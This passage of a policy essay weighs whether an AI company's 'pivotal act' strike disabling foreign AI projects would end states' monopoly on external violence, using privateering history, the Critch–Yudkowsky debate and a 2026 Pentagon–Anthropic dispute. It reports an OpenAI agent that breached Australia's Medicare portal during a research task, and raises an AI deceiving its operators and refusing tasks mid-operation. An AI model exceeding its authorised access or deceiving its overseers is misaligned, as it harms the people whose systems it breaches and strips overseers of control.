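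He also thinks the plan would do harm even if nobody carried it out. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Some would eventually leave and tell others about the plan. Rival companies would then race harder and take more risks because they feared an attack. If the company did attack, it would be relying on an AI that might be deceiving it.

Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but he objects to AI companies preparing to do it. His sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), argues that many people and institutions could change the world's direction through separate acts, which would be harder to coordinate but less risky.

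### Licensed, approved or disowned

A strike would have a different legal and political meaning depending on what the company's home state did about it.

| | Licensed beforehand | Approved afterwards | Disowned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The state, though the company may choose targets and timing | The company, then the state adopts its decision | The company |
| Who owns the means? | The company | The company | The company |
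| Who answers abroad? | The state | The state, once it approves | The company; the state too if it fails to prevent or punish the attack |
| Closest precedent | Privateering | The deniable ventures of James I's day | Piracy or an unauthorized raid |

Thomson's ownership test does not separate these versions, because the company owns the AI in all of them. The decision test does.

A company that carried out AI strikes under a state licence would be a privateer in almost every respect. The state would authorize the use of force abroad, and the company would supply the means and choose when to use them. Such a strike would not strictly be private, since the company would be acting on the state's authority. The August 2026 memorandum does not go this far, because it requires officials to approve each operation and bars them from approving a use of force.

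A licence to disable foreign AI projects in peacetime would in one way go further than the old commissions did. Those commissions required a war or a proven loss to justify an attack, and a company worried about what its rival might build next year would have neither.

In the second version, the company strikes first and the government approves after seeing that the strike has worked. James I's advisers wanted this kind of choice over the Virginia Company. Modern law makes approval riskier for the government. In 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the seizure. The International Court of Justice ruled the next year that his endorsement had turned the continuing occupation into an act of the Iranian state. A government that endorsed a company's strike would likewise have to answer for it.

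But a government could benefit from a strike without approving it. James I could profit from Virginia only if the gentlemen behind the venture gave him something. By contrast, if a company disabled the leading AI projects of its country's main rival, its government would gain an advantage even if it said nothing. Foreign governments would then judge that government's attitude mainly by whether it prosecuted anyone.

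If the home government disowned the strike, the company would have acted on its own decision, with its own means and without state backing. At sea that would be piracy. But the modern law of piracy mostly covers attacks on ships and aircraft on the high seas, so an attack on computers in another country is closer to the Jameson Raid, which Britain had to punish as well as disown.

### Breaking the rule and ending it

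States have violated the monopoly on external violence many times without ending it. Russia used Wagner for years while denying that it controlled the group, but other governments did not conclude that they could openly use such groups themselves. A private AI strike would reverse the monopoly only if states came to accept private attacks as legitimate or lost the ability to punish them.

Private AI strikes would need more than one government's consent to become accepted practice. The Confederacy licensed privateers in 1861, but neutral governments kept the privateers' prizes out of their ports. The settlement would be in greater danger if the targets' governments responded by licensing companies of their own. Each government could say it was only responding to the others, and private attacks could become normal without anyone having defended them in principle.

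For a strike to reverse the settlement, states would also have to remain unable to punish the company, and the company would have to be free to decide on the next attack. Woodes Rogers pardoned pirates in the Bahamas partly because he was too weak to fight them, but piracy there had ended by 1729. Trump pardoned the Blackwater guards, but nobody concluded that contractors could now start wars.

A publicly licensed strike could therefore do more damage to the state monopoly on external violence than a disowned one. If other states copied the licence, they would bring back the system they abolished in 1856. A disowned attack could destroy far more and still be only a crime, as long as governments could treat it as one.

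### Could a government still punish the company?

The main argument for reversal is the company's power. A company that could disable every important AI project abroad could probably do similar damage to its own government's computers. Prosecutors might charge its directors, but ministers would have to consider how the company could retaliate and whether the government could manage without its services.

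A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, gives some evidence about that dependence. The two sides disagreed about the conditions a company could place on the government's use of its product. The dispute was not a private AI strike, since Anthropic did not attack anyone or claim a right to.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In February 2026 it was the only AI model used for the military's most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Under the terms described in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous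 warfare.

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would either exclude it from defence work as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

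Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. According to Deseret News (2026), Hegseth also said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months during the changeover and accused it of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations.

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, argued that Congress, the president and government agencies should make the rules, and that letting a company add its own was "not democratic" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). He also feared that Claude might fail or refuse a task in the middle of a battle. Fortune (2026) traces this fear to January, when American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked its partner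 Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic described this as a routine question, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in one of the resulting cases, made the argument more carefully. It accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but denied that a company could become part of military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

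Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. He agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He objected that current AI was too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which could turn commercially available records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

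Two federal courts reached different results under different laws. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It found that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual, because the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing authorized work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

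In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling left American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely.

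Calling the contract term a "veto" overstates the company's power, because the company could neither monitor nor enforce it. The Pentagon's practical worry is harder to dismiss, because whoever trains the next version of a model influences what an army can do with it, whatever the contract says. Both sides still agreed that the government decides when to use force, but they disagreed about whether a supplier may refuse to help with some uses of it.

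The dispute gives mixed evidence about whether a government could punish such a company. The Pentagon depended on Claude enough to want it for another six months, and it kept discussing a contract with Anthropic immediately after the ban. But it could also cut off an important supplier as soon as its deadline passed, and Anthropic responded by suing. A company willing to attack foreign rivals might not respond so peacefully.

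The case for reversal also depends on imitation. If one company struck and kept its gains, others would have reason to prepare their own strikes, if only because they expected to be attacked next. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from power, because a completely successful strike would leave no foreign rival to copy it, and a company whose strike failed would probably be weak enough to punish. The states' monopoly would be in most danger from a partial success, in which the company became too useful for its home state to punish while some of its foreign rivals survived. The rivals' governments might then let them strike back.

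### How states have responded to private attacks

Private attacks have often led states to tighten their control, which is a reason to doubt that a private AI strike would reverse the settlement. The United States passed the Neutrality Act of 1794 in response to French recruiting of American privateers. After the Jameson Raid, Britain put its own officer in charge of the British South Africa Company's forces. South Africa restricted military companies after Executive Outcomes' wars, and Russia brought most of Wagner under its defence ministry after the group's 2023 mutiny.

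But each of these episodes embarrassed or threatened a government. States were more forgiving when private violence succeeded. Elizabeth I shared in the profits of Drake's raid on Peru, and Charles II's government knighted Henry Morgan after he sacked Panama. After Clive's conquest of Bengal, Parliament first took a share of the East India Company's gains and imposed serious controls only when the company ran out of money. So there is good reason to expect a crackdown after a failed AI strike, but much less after a successful one.

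A modern government would face a pressure that Clive's did not, because the nawab of Bengal had no way to hold London accountable for Plassey. If an American company disabled AI projects in China, the Chinese government could threaten the United States directly, and it might not wait to find out whether Washington had approved. Since both countries have nuclear weapons, Washington would have a strong reason to arrest the company's directors quickly and in public. Thomson thought this kind of pressure had produced the state monopoly on external violence, and it would apply even if the strike had benefited the United States.

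A June 2026 incident in Australia is a small example of how a government might react. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, hacked the government's Medicare Statistics Portal while working on a health research task (*OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, Health Tech World, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. This was not a private AI strike. Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone at OpenAI chose the portal as a target or wanted to coerce Australia.

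The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra as well.

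Albanese considered the direct effects minor, yet by November Information Age was reporting that Australia planned an AI crackdown. If an accident with small effects could provoke that, a deliberate attack would presumably provoke a much stronger response. But OpenAI was a foreign company, and Australia could not supervise its agents in the United States without Washington's help.

The breach also exposes a weakness in the decision test, which assumes that some person or government chose to use force. An agent can take a harmful step that nobody chose, and a company could blame its software much as James I's advisers planned to blame private gentlemen. The territorial rule deals with this better because other states can hold a government to account for failing to prevent an attack from computers in its country, whether or not they can find anyone who made the decision.

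### Where privateers are a poor guide

Privateers were almost always weaker than navies. A government that wanted to stop them could cancel their commissions, close its ports and send warships after anyone who kept raiding. A company with a long lead in AI, however, might be stronger than its government in the one area that mattered.

Chartered companies are a better comparison in this respect. The East India Company defeated Asian rulers with an army that eventually outnumbered those of many European states. The Dutch East India Company's charter barred the state from using the company's ships and guns without the company's consent, a much firmer restriction than the one Anthropic wanted. Like an AI company today, both could do things abroad that their governments could not easily do themselves.

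AI companies still lack most of the powers that made the chartered companies governments. They do not rule territory, try criminals or collect taxes, and no state has given them the right to make war. They are also easier to reach. Clive was months away from London by sea, but an AI company's directors usually live in the country that would want to arrest them. Its data centres need land and a great deal of electricity, so a government would not have to defeat the company's AI if it could cut off the power first.

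A government would have to act in time, however. The British government often learned of a war in India too late to do much except accept the result. A company's AI might disable its targets within hours, which would leave ministers in the same position even if the company were based in the same city.

Privateers wanted money, so states could control them through bonds, prize courts and closed ports. Governments could put similar pressure on a company that attacked its rivals for commercial gain by closing their markets to it. A company that sincerely believed it was preventing human extinction would have nothing to sell and would hardly worry about losing a bond. It would resemble the *Alabama*, whose captain did not need to sell his captures. The company might also plan to strike only once, so threatening its future business would do little to deter it.

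These differences make it more likely that a government would be unable to punish a strike, but not that governments would accept one. States tolerated privateers for centuries partly because no privateer could threaten the state that had licensed him. A government would have more reason to suppress a company that could threaten it.

### Necessity and standing

A company's best defence would be necessity. Criminal law in many countries excuses a person who breaks the law to prevent an imminent and much greater harm when no lawful alternative exists. If a foreign laboratory were about to release an AI that would kill everyone, and no government would act in time, destroying its computers would seem a small wrong by comparison.

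The company would have to be right about how dangerous the foreign project was, and right that a strike would stop it, that no government could do so first, and that the company's own AI was safe. The last condition is especially hard to meet if Yudkowsky is right that any AI capable of a pivotal act is extremely dangerous to operate. A company that struck might cause the disaster it was trying to prevent, or start a war between nuclear powers.

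Critch's reply, which includes the heading "It Matters Who Does Things", is about who is entitled to act. Even if someone should be ready to shut down a dangerous project, an AI company is a poor choice, because it competes with the project it would judge and has no authority over the people it would harm. Vattel reserved war to the sovereign for a similar reason, because the whole nation would bear the consequences of one citizen's attack.

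One commenter on Critch's post objected that there is little point in telling people who talk about pivotal acts that the job belongs to the United Nations, because they expect the UN and governments to ignore the danger. "Humanity should do X", the commenter wrote, "is not a plan." This is the strongest objection to Critch, and he cannot answer it by pointing to a company's lack of authority, because if the alternative were extinction, most people would care more about survival than about who had the right to act.

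But a company would find it very hard to know that it was in that position. It would have to conclude that persuasion had failed, and it would be judging its own competitors. Even a medieval merchant who really had been robbed needed his king's permission to seize anything. The Anthropic dispute also suggests that governments can act against an AI company within days when they want to, although in that case the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on the use of AI.

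Even a sound defence of necessity would not reverse the monopoly. A court that acquits a hiker who broke into a cabin to survive a blizzard does not give other hikers the right to enter cabins, and it keeps the power to judge the next case. States could likewise acquit a company that had prevented a catastrophe, provided they still had the power to put it on trial. If they instead let each company decide for itself when a foreign rival had become too dangerous, any company could claim necessity, just as each side in a medieval war claimed to be the injured party.
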